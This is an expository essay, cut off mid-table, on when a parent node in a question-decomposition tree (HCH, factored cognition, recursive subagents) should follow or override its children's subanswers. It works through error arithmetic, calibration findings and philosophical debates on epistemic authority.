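# When a parent node in a decomposition tree should follow its children's answers and when it should override them

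## The choice a parent node faces

A decomposition tree is a way of answering a question that is too big for one worker. The worker splits the question into subquestions, other workers answer them, and the first worker builds an answer from theirs. Those workers may split their own subquestions again, which forms a tree with the original question at the root. The worker that asks a subquestion is the parent, the worker that answers it is the child, and the child's answer is a subanswer. Any worker between the root and the bottom of the tree is both a parent and a child. A worker can be a person or a language model (a program that produces text, like the ones behind ChatGPT).

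Eventually, a subanswer will contradict the answer the parent would have given without asking anyone. The parent can defer by using the subanswer or override it by giving its own answer. This choice also affects the worker above, which receives the parent's answer as a subanswer.

### One question and three subquestions

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, by Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, gives an example in which a language model must decide whether Scooby-Doo, the cartoon dog, could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The model splits the question into three subquestions and answers each in a separate context, without seeing the original question. It answers that Scooby-Doo is a Great Dane, that an average Great Dane is 32 to 36 inches tall at the shoulder and weighs 120 to 200 pounds, and that an average kangaroo pouch is about 12 inches deep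 and 8 inches wide. In the combination step, the model sees the original question with the three subanswers and answers no.

The model first sends out the subquestions that stand alone, then writes their answers into the subquestions that depend on them and sends those out. For example, it can't ask about Great Danes until the first child has named the breed. If that child had said "beagle", the next child would have received a question about beagles and answered it correctly, but that answer would not have helped with the original question.

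Suppose the child answering the pouch question mistakenly uses figures for the kangaroo's whole body and returns "about 4 feet deep and 3 feet across". A Great Dane would fit in that, so the three subanswers together imply yes. The parent has no pouch measurements of its own, only a vague prior that pouches are small. The tree gives the right answer only if the parent overrides the subanswers.

In the reverse case, the child returns the correct 12 inches, but the parent guesses that the pouch is larger because it is thinking of a six-foot kangaroo. Overriding the child would now replace a right answer with a wrong one. The two cases look much the same to the parent, because in both the child's number conflicts with its own guess.

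### Factored cognition and HCH

The research organisation Ought turned the general idea into a project, *Factored Cognition*. It starts with the questions a person could answer in 15 minutes at a computer, then lets that person hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves. Each copy is just as capable, has 15 minutes of subjective time, and replies at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. If every copy has 100 assistants of its own, and so on down, the tree becomes enormous although nobody works for more than 15 minutes. Factored cognition refers to mechanisms like this, which replace one long stretch of thought with many small, mostly independent tasks. Because the tasks are mostly independent, workers don't know the big picture, so the child who gets the pouch wrong can't notice that its figure makes the final answer absurd.

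HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", takes the idea to its limit. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano, who first posted the definition in January 2016, called it the best way he had to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, but said it had plenty of problems.

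Nothing in the definition makes the tree stop. Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's post, points out that a Hugh who passes every question on unchanged creates an infinite tree that never does any work, whereas a Hugh who answers what he can and splits only what is too complicated gets answers back. It is very unclear how much such a tree could achieve. Another commenter asked about a tree with ten levels, in which each person gets ten queries and one day to think. Christiano guessed that this could roughly get from no calculus to general relativity, but admitted that most people are less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day isn't enough to get fluent even in calculus.

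The definition also doesn't require Hugh to believe the machine. When he doubts an answer, he handles it however he ordinarily would. Every node is a copy of him, so the same habit repeats at every level of the tree.

Real systems now have this tree structure. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study models that call themselves on subtasks in isolated contexts. They prove that any computable problem has a recursive decomposition in which each subtask needs exponentially less text in view than ordinary generation in a single sequence. This result concerns memory and doesn't guarantee that a fallible worker's subanswers will be right. OpenAI offers a multi-agent feature in which a root agent starts subagents, which can start their own, with no fixed limit on depth. OpenAI automatically adds instructions telling every agent in the tree that all of them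 are "equally intelligent and capable".

### Why oversight researchers want trees

Speed and tidiness are enough reason for a software company to split up a task, but people who work on overseeing AI have another. Google DeepMind's safety strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), explains that once a model is more capable than its overseers, they may be unable to tell whether one of its outputs is good or bad. It proposes amplified oversight, which systematically reduces a question too hard to supervise directly to questions that the researchers "hypothesize can be supervised". For example, no reviewer can vouch for a large program at one sitting, but many reviewers might each vouch for one function, and if someone can combine their verdicts soundly, the whole program gets a check that no single reviewer could give it.

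Ought explains the same motive by distinguishing process-based systems, in which people supervise the steps of reasoning, from outcome-based systems, in which they supervise only the final result. A decomposition tree turns the steps into separate questions and answers that an overseer can read.

There is some evidence that this helps, though it comes from an old model that shares its base with Claude 1.3. Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave the model 1,200 questions from four question sets. It got 86.0 percent right when it reasoned step by step in one context and 81.8 percent when it answered subquestions in separate contexts. But with separate contexts, its answers depended more on the written reasoning. When the researchers planted mistakes in that reasoning, the final answer changed 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 9.6 percent for ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

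The researchers consider that sensitivity a virtue, and it is one for an overseer, who learns nothing from reasoning that the model ignores. But it also means that bad subanswers can change the parent's answer more than three times as often.

### The case for each policy

The four-foot pouch illustrates the argument for overriding. If every parent defers, no worker above the mistaken child will dispute the figure, and the error will reach the root looking like the product of a careful process. The parent is well placed to catch the error because it has the original question, which the child never saw, and the other subanswers to compare. The child also has no special authority, since it is the same person as the parent in HCH and the same model in OpenAI's feature. Some people who grade such systems clearly expect parents to use their judgment. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well language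 models manage other models, lists as one mark of excellent behaviour that the main agent compares helper outputs with each other "rather than trusting one blindly".

Defenders of deference can reply that somebody built the tree because the parent was not good enough alone. If its own opinion about pouches were reliable, it would not have needed to ask. Asking a child can improve accuracy only when the two disagree, because agreement leaves the parent's answer unchanged. A parent that overrides every disagreement therefore gives the same answers it would have given without the tree, after much more computation.

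Even when parent and child are equally able, the child has the advantage of having spent all its time on one narrow question. It may have looked the answer up, and it may have had a hundred assistants below it. If it had assistants, a parent near the root that overrides it is setting fifteen minutes of its own work against the work of thousands. Bad overrides do further harm in training by amplification, because the model learns to imitate the tree's answers, including any errors the overrides introduced.

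Overrides also matter to the overseer who reads the tree afterwards, because an override can rest on a belief that appears nowhere in the record. Radhakrishnan and colleagues concede that their own method allows this, since at the last step the model can still ignore subanswers that don't fit its biases.

Christiano saw a version of this tension in HCH from the start, where a cautious human makes the system weaker but also more likely to stay faithful to what that human wants. I don't think either side wins on argument alone, but part of the disagreement is factual, because it concerns whether the parent or the child is right more often when they differ. The rule that minimizes error is based on that fact.

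People seem to rely on subanswers they are given. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried a method in which a model divides a task into subtasks, fills in the answers it is confident about as editable suggestions, and leaves the rest to the person. Committees of three people got 62.5 percent of 3,957 items right without help and 64.5 percent with it. On the items the model gets wrong alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent, while on the items it gets right, their accuracy rose by 11.5 points. The comparison is observational, so it doesn't prove that the pre-filled answers caused the change. Still, the results are what one would expect if people deferred to a fairly good child. They got more answers right overall but corrected fewer of the child's mistakes, which is a bad trade if their job is to catch those mistakes.

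### Three different acts

People use "override" loosely for things that have quite different consequences, and the kangaroo is useful for telling them apart.

The parent might reject one subanswer. It decides that no pouch is four feet deep, uses one foot instead, keeps the other two subanswers, and concludes that the dog won't fit. Anyone who reads the tree can see which subanswer the parent rejected, and can ask another child the same question or look up the answer.

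The parent might instead reject the conclusion that the subanswers imply. It leaves all three figures unchanged, sees that they imply yes, and answers no. This can be stubbornness, but if the conclusion is plainly false, something behind it has gone wrong, even if the parent can't identify what. The decomposition may have left out a question. In the example, nobody asked how far the pouch opens, and a dog that would fit inside a four-foot pouch might not fit through its opening.

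In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe a case with much higher stakes, in which a safety assessment combines many pieces of evidence about a new AI system. Each piece can be correct, up to its stated uncertainty, and the assessment can still be disastrously overconfident if the pieces share assumptions and methods and whoever combined them misjudged how correlated their uncertainties are. A parent would be right to reject such a conclusion even if every child's answer were correct. But the next reader would learn very little from the rejection, because they would see only three subanswers and a final answer that doesn't follow from them.

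Finally, the parent might answer the question without decomposing it, as when it reads the question about Scooby-Doo and answers no. This is often sensible. Vaniver's version of Hugh does this with any question he can already answer, and OpenAI recommends a single agent when the task is small or when each step depends directly on the one before. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), which concerns agents that delegate to subagents, does not require delegation in its grading instructions either. A subtask succeeds if the answer is correct and any delegation that took place was useful, but an agent that keeps forwarding nearly its whole goal to subagents fails even if the final answer is right.

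Declining to decompose a question relies on the same confidence in the parent's own belief as overriding does, but it happens before any child has produced an answer. A measure of overriding that counts contradictions between parents and children will therefore miss these cases.

### What the parent can see

How well a parent can judge a subanswer depends on what the child returns with it. If the child returns only "4 feet deep", the parent can check that only against its own vague memory of kangaroos. *“It’s Hard to Eval” Is a Product Smell*, a practitioner's essay on product design, describes a similar case in business, where a data agent reports that net revenue for a product last quarter was $4.21M and the user can verify the figure only by redoing the work.

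If the child also gives its reasons ("the animal measures about four feet, so the pouch does too"), a parent who knows nothing about pouches can see that the inference is bad. If the child gives its source, the parent can open the page and find that the figure describes the whole animal. In both cases the parent is checking the child's work rather than weighing its own belief against the child's, so its limited knowledge matters much less.

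This matters more in deeper trees. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegation among AI agents, argues that a bare endorsement has to be trusted through every intermediary that relays it, and that none of them learns anything from it. A record that workers can retrieve reduces the dependence on trust, as long as nobody has tampered with it and somebody can check its claims. In OpenAI's feature, a subagent's final answer goes directly to its parent, so what the parent learns depends a good deal on what the subagent wrote there. In one of OpenAI's code examples, the root agent looks up one of two proposals itself before waiting for its subagents, then uses the result to check their comparison.

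A child's reasons can also mislead its parent. A model's stated reasoning is not always the reasoning that produced its answer, a problem Radhakrishnan and colleagues set out to reduce. Bowkis and colleagues warn that when training rewards a model for human approval, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A parent may find such a child's explanation entirely convincing, and can then discover the mistake only by checking the source or having the question attempted again.

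## Following or overriding a single subanswer: the rule that minimizes error

Suppose a child returns an answer with no reasons or source to check, and it contradicts the answer the parent would have given alone. The parent knows from earlier questions of the same sort how often each of them is right. The child's share of correct answers is the child reliability, r, and the parent's share when working alone is the parent knowledge, c. Say r is 0.80 and c is 0.65.

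### Comparing averages

A parent that always defers is right whenever the child is right, so it scores 0.80, while a parent that always overrides scores 0.65. If those are the only two policies available, the parent should use the answer from whichever worker has the higher average score.

One possible objection is that r and c are averages over every question, including the many on which parent and child agree, while the parent only has a choice to make when their answers differ. The child may reach 80 percent by answering easy questions that the parent would have got right anyway, and do worse than the parent when they disagree.

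A subtraction rules this out. On every question, either both workers are right, only the child is right, only the parent is right, or both are wrong. So r is the share both get right plus the share only the child gets right, and c is the share both get right plus the share only the parent gets right. Take c from r and the shared successes cancel:

r − c = (share only the child gets right) − (share only the parent gets right)

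When both answers are wrong, it makes no difference which one the parent chooses. So if the child's average accuracy, r, is greater than the parent's, c, the child is right in more of their disagreements than the parent is. The difference, as a share of all questions, is r − c, which here is 15 in every hundred.

Correlated errors don't change this. The table shows possible outcomes for 100 two-answer questions, with the averages fixed at 0.80 and 0.65.

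| How the errors are related | Both right | Only child right | Only parent right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They overlap as little as possible | 45 | 35 | 20 | 0 |
| They are independent | 52 | 28 | 13 | 7 |
| The parent makes every mistake the child makes | 65 | 15 | 0 | 20 |

The child gets 15 more questions right than the parent in every row, but the number of disagreements falls from 55 to 15. The number of questions that only the parent gets right limits how much any override policy can improve on always following the child. With independent errors, a perfect judge of disagreements would score 0.93. If the parent makes every mistake the child makes, every override replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Two copies of one language model are probably nearer the bottom of the table than the top, so a parent running on the same model as its child can catch fewer errors than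 the child's 20 percent error rate suggests.

### Questions the parent knows better than usual

An average of 0.65 can hide a lot of variation. Suppose the parent is 95 percent right on 30 percent of the questions and only 52 percent right on the rest, which still averages 0.65. Someone who has worked with kangaroos but never owned a dog might be like this on questions about Scooby-Doo and pouches. If the child is 80 percent right on both kinds of question, the parent can beat both blanket policies by overriding only where it is strong:

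0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.845

The subtraction works within each kind of question as well as overall, so the same rule can be applied to each kind separately. The gain over always following the child is the share of questions on which the parent overrides, times how much more accurate the parent is than the child on those questions. Here that is 0.30 × 0.15, or 0.045.

The parent has to compare its own reliability with the child's on those same questions. This is easy to get wrong because questions that one worker finds easy are often easy for everyone, so the parent's confidence is often also a reason to trust the child. Suppose the child is 97 percent right on the parent's strong questions and about 73 percent right on the others, which again averages 0.80. The parent is still 95 percent right on its strong questions, well above the child's overall average, but overriding there now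 lowers the score to 0.794.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, prove that no rule based on the child alone can handle this kind of variation. Their proof uses a reliability frontier, which is how reliable a child must be before seeing its subanswer raises a particular parent's accuracy. The frontier can be calculated from how often the parent is right on its own, after seeing a right subanswer, and after seeing a wrong one.

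frontier = (alone − after a wrong one) ÷ (after a right one − after a wrong one)

A parent that always defers is right exactly when the subanswer is right, so its frontier is c. A parent that resists some bad subanswers has a lower frontier. For example, if it scores 0.65 alone, 0.95 after a right subanswer and 0.40 after a wrong one, its frontier is 0.25 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.45, so it would benefit even from a child that was wrong slightly more often than right.

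In the example with the strong and weak questions, a parent that defers has a frontier of 0.95 on the strong ones and 0.52 on the weak ones, and the child's 0.80 lies between them. Kawada and Kellis show that whenever this happens, a rule that treats the child the same way on every question does worse than one that also considers the parent's competence. Here, always trusting the child loses 4.5 points compared with selective override, and never trusting the child loses almost 20.

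### When the parent's confidence is wrong

Selective override needs a parent that is calibrated, meaning that when it is 95 percent confident, it is right 95 percent of the time. If the parent is really right on only 75 percent of the questions it calls 95 percent, the score becomes

0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.785

which is worse than never overriding at all. Underconfidence is less dangerous. A parent that is right 95 percent of the time but only claims 70 percent will never override this child, so it misses the extra 4.5 points but keeps the 0.80.

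Overconfidence on this scale is plausible. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, gave language models two-option questions, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. They calculated the confidence of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, from the raw scores it assigned to the two options, and compared it with the model's accuracy on 40,000 questions. Confidence matched accuracy best when they divided the raw scores by 3.3, which turns a raw confidence of 95 percent into about 71 percent. A parent that relied on the raw figure would override a child with 80 percent reliability when it should defer. Even after the correction, confidence and accuracy differed by about 9 percentage points on average, so a parent whose corrected confidence is a few points above its child's reliability may not be more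 accurate than the child.

The researchers then told the model that an adviser, a second model they had invented, had a stated accuracy and had chosen the other option. They compared the model's response with that of an ideal observer. Suppose the model is 75 percent confident in 25.3, and an adviser with 70 percent accuracy says 16.8. The possibility that the model is right and the adviser wrong has a weight of 0.75 × 0.30, or 0.225. The possibility that the adviser is right and the model wrong has a weight of 0.25 × 0.70, or 0.175. The model should therefore keep its answer but lower its confidence to about 56 percent. If the adviser's accuracy were 80 percent, the weights would be 0.15 and 0.20, and the model should switch.

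With two options, the ideal observer switches to the adviser's answer exactly when the adviser's accuracy exceeds the observer's own confidence. This calculation assumes that their errors are independent. The models that Kumaran and colleagues tested gave too much weight to contradiction. By the same calculation, a parent should become less confident even when it is justified in overriding a child. A parent that starts at 95 percent and overrides an 80 percent child should end up only about 83 percent sure, and should report that figure to the worker above.

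Calibration alone doesn't make overrides useful. A parent that reports 65 percent confidence on every question can be perfectly calibrated, but it will never have reason to override this child. To gain from overriding, it also has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Gemma did fairly well at this. Given a random pair of its answers, one right and one wrong, it was more confident in the right one 88 percent of the time.

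### More than two possible answers

When a question has ten possible answers, parent and child can disagree and both be wrong, so it matters which wrong answers the child tends to give. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, takes this into account. Kawada and Kellis set out the version for a single supplied answer.

The parent starts with a probability for each option. It multiplies the probability of the child's answer by r, because a child that is right would have given that answer. It multiplies the probability of its own favourite by 1 − r, because the child must be wrong if the favourite is right, and then by e, the share of the child's errors that would land on the particular answer it gave. As long as no third answer is in serious contention, the parent should follow the child if

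(probability of the child's answer) × r > (probability of the parent's favourite) × (1 − r) × e

Suppose the parent gives 70 percent probability to its favourite answer and 25 percent to the child's answer, and spreads the remaining 5 percent over the other eight. If the child's errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong answers, the condition becomes 0.25 × r > 0.70 × (1 − r) ÷ 9, which holds when r is above about 0.24.

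This threshold is surprisingly low, since a parent that is 70 percent confident in its own answer should switch to the answer of a child that is wrong about three times in four. It should switch because the child's answer matches the parent's second choice. A child that is wrong has nine wrong answers to choose from and would seldom pick that one, so the match is much more likely if the child is right. At the threshold, the parent is still unsure after seeing the child's answer, with a little under half its confidence on each of the two answers.

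The threshold for r depends heavily on which answer the child returns. If the child had returned one of the eight answers that the parent considered unlikely, at about 0.6 percent each, r would have to exceed 0.93. Comparing averages ignores these differences, so a parent that knows its own probabilities can do better than rely on that comparison. With only two options, all of the child's errors fall on the same wrong answer, so e is 1 and the rule reduces to comparing the parent's confidence with r.

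Now suppose the child's errors cluster, so that if the parent's favourite is right, 80 percent of the child's errors fall on the answer the child has just returned. The parent should follow only if 0.25 × r > 0.70 × (1 − r) × 0.80, which raises the threshold for r to about 0.69. The parent should therefore follow a child that is right 60 percent of the time if its errors scatter, but override it if they cluster. It should follow a child that is right 80 percent of the time in both cases, but it should end up 92 percent sure of its answer if the errors scatter and only about 62 percent sure if they cluster.

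Errors are likely to cluster like this when parent and child are alike. Kawada and Kellis use the sum 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and imagine a calculator that reports 137. A worker that carries a 4 instead of a 3 will also get 137. A parent prone to that slip may give 137 a 25 percent chance before it receives any subanswer. A child built on the same model is prone to the same slip, so its 137 is weaker evidence than the same answer from an unrelated worker. A parent is more likely to adopt a wrong answer if it already gives that answer a high probability. Among sources with the same error rate, the most damaging is therefore the one whose errors all match the wrong answer the parent rates most probable.

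So correlated errors can determine whether a parent should follow or override a child in a single disagreement, even though they didn't affect the choice between always following and always overriding. When a child's answer matches the parent's second guess, the parent should consider how often that child gives that answer when it is wrong.

### Should the child's answer replace the parent's reasons?

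Philosophers have debated this choice for decades, with laypeople and experts in place of parents and children. Much of the debate goes back to an example by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, which Keren's *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* examines in detail. An investor must decide whether to sell some shares, and all he knows about his adviser is that she makes the right decision more often than he does. Suppose he makes up his own mind first, then gives her verdict some extra weight, which reverses his view in only some cases. His error rate falls to hers in the cases where he ends up agreeing with her, but stays as high as before where he still contradicts her. Raz concludes that the investor can match her accuracy only by letting her judgment replace his altogether, which he calls preemption.

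Linda Zagzebski applied this to belief in a 2012 book. In her view, the belief of an epistemic authority (someone a layperson has good grounds to think is better at getting the truth) is a reason that replaces the layperson's own reasons instead of being weighed against them. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls this the Track Record Argument and describes experiments that Zagzebski cites in support. A light has flashed green 75 percent of the time and red the rest, and the subject predicts the next colour. Rats always choose green and are right 75 percent of the time. People choose green only 75 percent of the time, so they are right about 62 percent of the time if they can't tell when red is coming.

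A parent that overrides without knowing anything special about the question is like a person guessing red. With r at 0.80 and c at 0.65, overriding a random half of the disagreements gives a score of 0.725, midway between always deferring and always overriding. Raz is right about such a parent, but his argument doesn't cover a parent that knows which questions it is good at, because he assumes that "there is no other relevant information available".

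Lackey similarly replies that a layperson who follows an expert unless she is certain the expert is wrong, or unless the expert's claim is highly doubtful, will do better than one who always follows. To apply such a policy, she must use the background knowledge that preemption requires her to set aside. Lackey also points out that even where always following is best, the expert's track record doesn't support replacing one's own reasons with the expert's word. Someone who kept all her own reasons but found that the expert's word outweighed them every time would be right just as often. For a parent node, then, the track-record argument bears on which answer to return but doesn't settle how to reach it.

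The two sides come closest to agreeing on a case of Zagzebski's, in which a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. Zagzebski assumes that the patient trusts his belief that the dose is too high more than his judgment that the doctor is a good guide to his health, so he can stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey objects that this is just weighing the evidence, and she seems to be right, since the patient is comparing his own confidence with the doctor's reliability. Still, a parent shouldn't reject everything it finds absurd. *Preemptive Authority*, a defence of preemption against cases like this one, argues that some outrageous expert judgments are true and that laypeople can rationally accept them. The ten-option example supports this, because the parent should follow a child that is right 95 percent of the time, with evenly spread errors, even when the child's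 answer is one the parent thought unlikely.

Defenders of deference have a good answer to Lackey's exceptions. If a layperson can reliably spot an expert's mistakes about certain claims, the expert isn't the better judge of those claims, and the layperson never had to defer on them. But if authority has to be settled one claim at a time, "follow the authority" just means "follow whoever is more likely to be right about this claim". A parent that overrides its child on the questions where the parent is 95 percent accurate follows this rule. The remaining disagreement is whether a parent that is less accurate on average can tell which questions those are.

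For overriding to help, the parent has to be fairly good at identifying the questions on which it is more accurate than the child. Suppose it still overrides on 30 percent of the questions, but is now 95 percent accurate on some of those and 52 percent accurate on the rest. To beat the child's 0.80 on the overridden questions, it must be 95 percent accurate on about 65 percent of them. If the parent chose which questions to override at random, that share would be only 30 percent, and its score over all questions would drop to about 0.755. A parent that can't identify the questions it is better at should follow the child on all of them, as Raz recommends.

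A parent can sometimes tell that a child's answer is wrong even when the parent is worse at the task. If the calculator had reported 138 for 4 × 28 + 15, even a parent that often gets such sums wrong could reject it. Four times eight ends in 2, and adding 15 makes the last digit 7, so 138 can't be right. The parent can check this without working out the full answer, and its own attempt is now more likely to be right than the child's. But 137 is also wrong and passes the same test, so a parent that treats a pass as proof will accept it.

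The parent may also have evidence that the child never saw. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend a limited form of preemption because an expert's belief usually results from evaluating the layperson's own evidence better than she did. If she added her own view, she would be counting the same evidence twice. This argument often fails in a decomposition tree, because the child sees only its own subquestion. If one child reports that an animal's pouch is four feet deep and another reports that the animal is five feet tall, the parent has a fact that the first child had no chance to consider.

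*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) describes how to use such evidence without falling back on one's own opinion by treating the adviser as a guru, which roughly means believing what one expects she would believe if she also had one's extra evidence. The parent would estimate what such a reliable child would have said about the pouch if it had been given the animal's height, which is probably not four feet. The parent doesn't use its own guess about pouches, but it does need to judge how the height bears on the question. If it can't, it may do better to defer.

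Critics of preemption also object to it when layperson and expert agree. Someone who sets aside her own good reasons and relies only on the expert's word ends up less confident than she could be, and has no other basis for her belief if the expert turns out to be a fraud. If a parent who is 75 percent sure and a child who is 80 percent sure independently choose the same one of two options, their combined confidence should be about 92 percent. A parent that discards its own view will report only 80 percent to the worker above. But if the two share all their mistakes, their agreement adds no evidence, and 92 percent would be badly overconfident.

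Keren accepts that preemption is often justified but doesn't think Raz's example shows it. An investor who can't decide whether to sell keeps the shares, so he has only two options. Someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgment, and she can make fewer errors than an expert by doing so in some of the cases where they disagree. In the table above, when errors are independent, a parent that abstains whenever it disagrees with its child answers 59 of every 100 questions and gets 7 wrong, while a parent that defers answers all 100 and gets 20 wrong. The parent that abstains also withholds 28 answers that the child had right. Abstaining is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a right one does good. But if the parent makes every mistake the child makes, the child is right whenever they disagree, so the parent that abstains withholds 15 right answers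 and still returns all 20 wrong ones.

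## Several subanswers and several levels: how each policy's errors add up

A parent usually needs more than one subanswer. In the kangaroo example it needed three, and one bad figure could make the conclusion wrong. A parent's children may be parents too, so the quality of each subanswer depends on the answers further down the tree. The rule for a single child still applies, but the parent now has to compare its own answer with the conclusion that the subanswers support together.

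### When every subanswer has to be right

Suppose a parent needs k subanswers, all of which must be right, and each is right with probability r. Given correct subanswers, the combination step works with probability m. A parent that defers to all its children is then right with a probability of about

m × rᵏ

Suppose every parent needs three subanswers, the combination step works 99 percent of the time, and the leaves (the workers at the bottom of the tree) are right 99 percent of the time. One level above the leaves, a parent is right with probability 0.99 × 0.99³, or 0.961. Its answer is a subanswer for the next level, where accuracy is 0.99 × 0.961³, or 0.878. Accuracy falls to 0.669 at the third level and below 0.30 at the fourth.

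Accuracy falls this fast because each added level roughly triples the number of steps. A three-level tree has 27 leaves and 13 combination steps, and all 40 have to be correct, which happens with probability 0.99⁴⁰. A fourth level raises the total to 121 steps.

Someone at the root who would be right 75 percent of the time without any tree should follow a tree with two levels below the root, because it is right 88 percent of the time. A tree with three levels is right only 67 percent of the time, so they should override it.

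In the second case, the root of the three-level tree receives subanswers that are each right 88 percent of the time. Each child is more reliable than the parent, but the conclusion they support together is less reliable than the parent. For a conclusion from three subanswers to be more reliable than a parent that is right 75 percent of the time, each child has to be right more than 91 percent of the time. With ten subanswers, each has to be right more than 97 percent of the time.

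Rejecting the whole conclusion is a crude remedy, though, because in about 85 percent of the cases where the three-level tree is wrong, exactly one of the root's three subanswers is wrong. If the root could correct half of those errors without making any right subanswer wrong, its accuracy would rise from 0.67 to 0.81, which is higher than either following or overriding achieves.

The best policy at the root also depends on the policy further down. Suppose each of the root's three children would have an accuracy of 0.92 if it overrode its own subtree, but only 0.878 if it followed it. If the children override, the root's accuracy from following them is 0.99 × 0.92³, or 0.771, and the root should follow after all. So a parent can't choose well from the depth of the tree alone.

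If every parent answers correctly 75 percent of the time on its own and picks the better of the two policies, accuracy never falls below 75 percent at any depth. But from the third level up, every parent overrides, so the work below it is wasted. Questions probably get harder towards the root, which would lower the parents' own accuracy there and make following their children worthwhile in deeper trees.

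### Shared errors and lucky recoveries

The formula assumes that the children's errors are independent and that one wrong subanswer always makes the conclusion wrong. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, and both make the tree look less reliable than it may be.

If three subanswers are each right with probability 0.878 and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.676. If the children always fail on the same questions, that rises to 0.878, because the errors are concentrated on fewer questions. If siblings succeed and fail together at every level, the three-level tree is right 96 percent of the time. If no two children are ever wrong together, all three are right with probability 0.633, only slightly lower than if their errors were independent.

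Recoveries matter even more. If the child had returned 14 inches for the kangaroo's pouch instead of 12, the Great Dane still wouldn't have fitted. If a parent still gives the right answer one time in ten when something has gone wrong below it or in its own step, the three-level tree is right 75 percent of the time, as often as the person at the root. If it recovers one time in five, the tree is right 82 percent of the time and the person should follow it. The decision to override depends on this recovery rate, which the simple formula sets to zero.

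Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that models often reach the right answer despite bad steps. They trained a small model to decide which player can force a win on a 4 × 4 Go board. The model calls itself on the board that results from each move it considers, and each call returns only "win" or "lose". On new positions like those in training, its final verdict was right 99.2 percent of the time, and it was right with a valid proof 96.9 percent of the time. A model of the same size that reasoned in one long sequence was right 96.9 percent of the time but had a valid proof for only 81.6 percent of positions, so it reached the right verdict through a faulty proof on about 15 percent of positions.

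A broken derivation will often reach the right verdict by chance when only two verdicts are possible, and less often when a question has many possible answers. The steps behind yes-or-no answers may therefore be much less reliable than the answers themselves, which matters to anyone estimating r from those answers.

### Errors that have a size

The 14-inch pouch is wrong, but only slightly. When subanswers are numbers, it makes sense to ask how far off they are. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Design and Analysis of LLM-Based Algorithms*, do this for systems that make many calls to a language model. They assume that the error in a parent's answer is at most

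the parent's own error + S × (the sum of the errors in its subanswers)

The sensitivity S is the most that the parent's answer can change per unit of error in one subanswer. If the parent adds its subanswers, S is 1, because a subanswer that is 5 too high makes the total 5 too high. If it averages three subanswers, S is one third.

Chen and colleagues prove that the error at the root is then at most the sum of all the workers' own errors, each multiplied by S once for every step between that worker and the root. In a tree where each parent has k children, each level has k times as many workers as the one above, and each worker's error counts S times as much. Each level's contribution is therefore k × S times that of the level above.

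In the same three-level tree, 40 workers each add an error of at most 0.01. If the parents add, k × S is 3 and the root can be off by up to 0.40. If they average, k × S is 1, every level contributes the same amount, and the root can be off by up to 0.04. If S is 0.2, k × S is 0.6, and the error stays below 0.025 however deep the tree gets. So depth is dangerous when parents pass on most of the error in each of several subanswers.

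To test their analysis, Chen and colleagues had Qwen-2-72B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Alibaba, work out the value of a variable from clues such as "A2 = B1 + B3". The system looked up the clue for A2, called itself to find B1 and B3, then calculated the result. The model rarely chose the wrong variables to look up, but it often got the arithmetic wrong. When the researchers prompted it to calculate step by step instead of answering at once, accuracy rose significantly, though the answers took more time and text. This makes sense, because better arithmetic reduces the error that every parent adds. They ran only ten trials for each setting, so the general pattern is more informative than the exact scores.

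The system also stored each value it had worked out, so that two parents needing the same variable could share one subanswer. Sharing saves work, but an error in a shared subanswer can reach the root along several paths, and the bound includes it once for each path.

These results don't determine exactly when a parent should override. The bound describes the worst case, in which every error shifts the answer in the same direction, but in practice some errors cancel. A parent whose own estimate is usually within 0.30 shouldn't reject a tree just because the tree's error could be as large as 0.40. The analysis also fails when a number must be converted to a yes or no. If a dog needs a pouch at least 30 inches deep, a change in depth from 12 to 14 inches doesn't affect the answer, but a change from 29 to 31 reverses it.

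### Several children on the same question

A parent can also give several children the same question and take the majority answer, so that two right answers outvote a wrong one. If three children each err independently with probability p on a yes-or-no question, the majority answer is wrong when at least two of them are wrong, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.20, that is 0.104.

The parent may miscount or misread the votes, so suppose it reports the wrong result with probability ε (epsilon). Its total error is then

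ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

The table compares this with the earlier kind of tree. The combination step, or the vote, goes wrong 1 percent of the time in both.

| Levels above the leaves | Three different subquestions, leaves at 0.99 | Majority of three, leaves at 0.99 | Three different subquestions, leaves at 0.80 | Majority of three, leaves at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
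| 1 | 0.961 | 0.990 | 0.507 | 0.888 |
| 2 | 0.878 | 0.990 | 0.129 | 0.956 |
| 3 | 0.669 | 0.990 | 0.002 | 0.984 |

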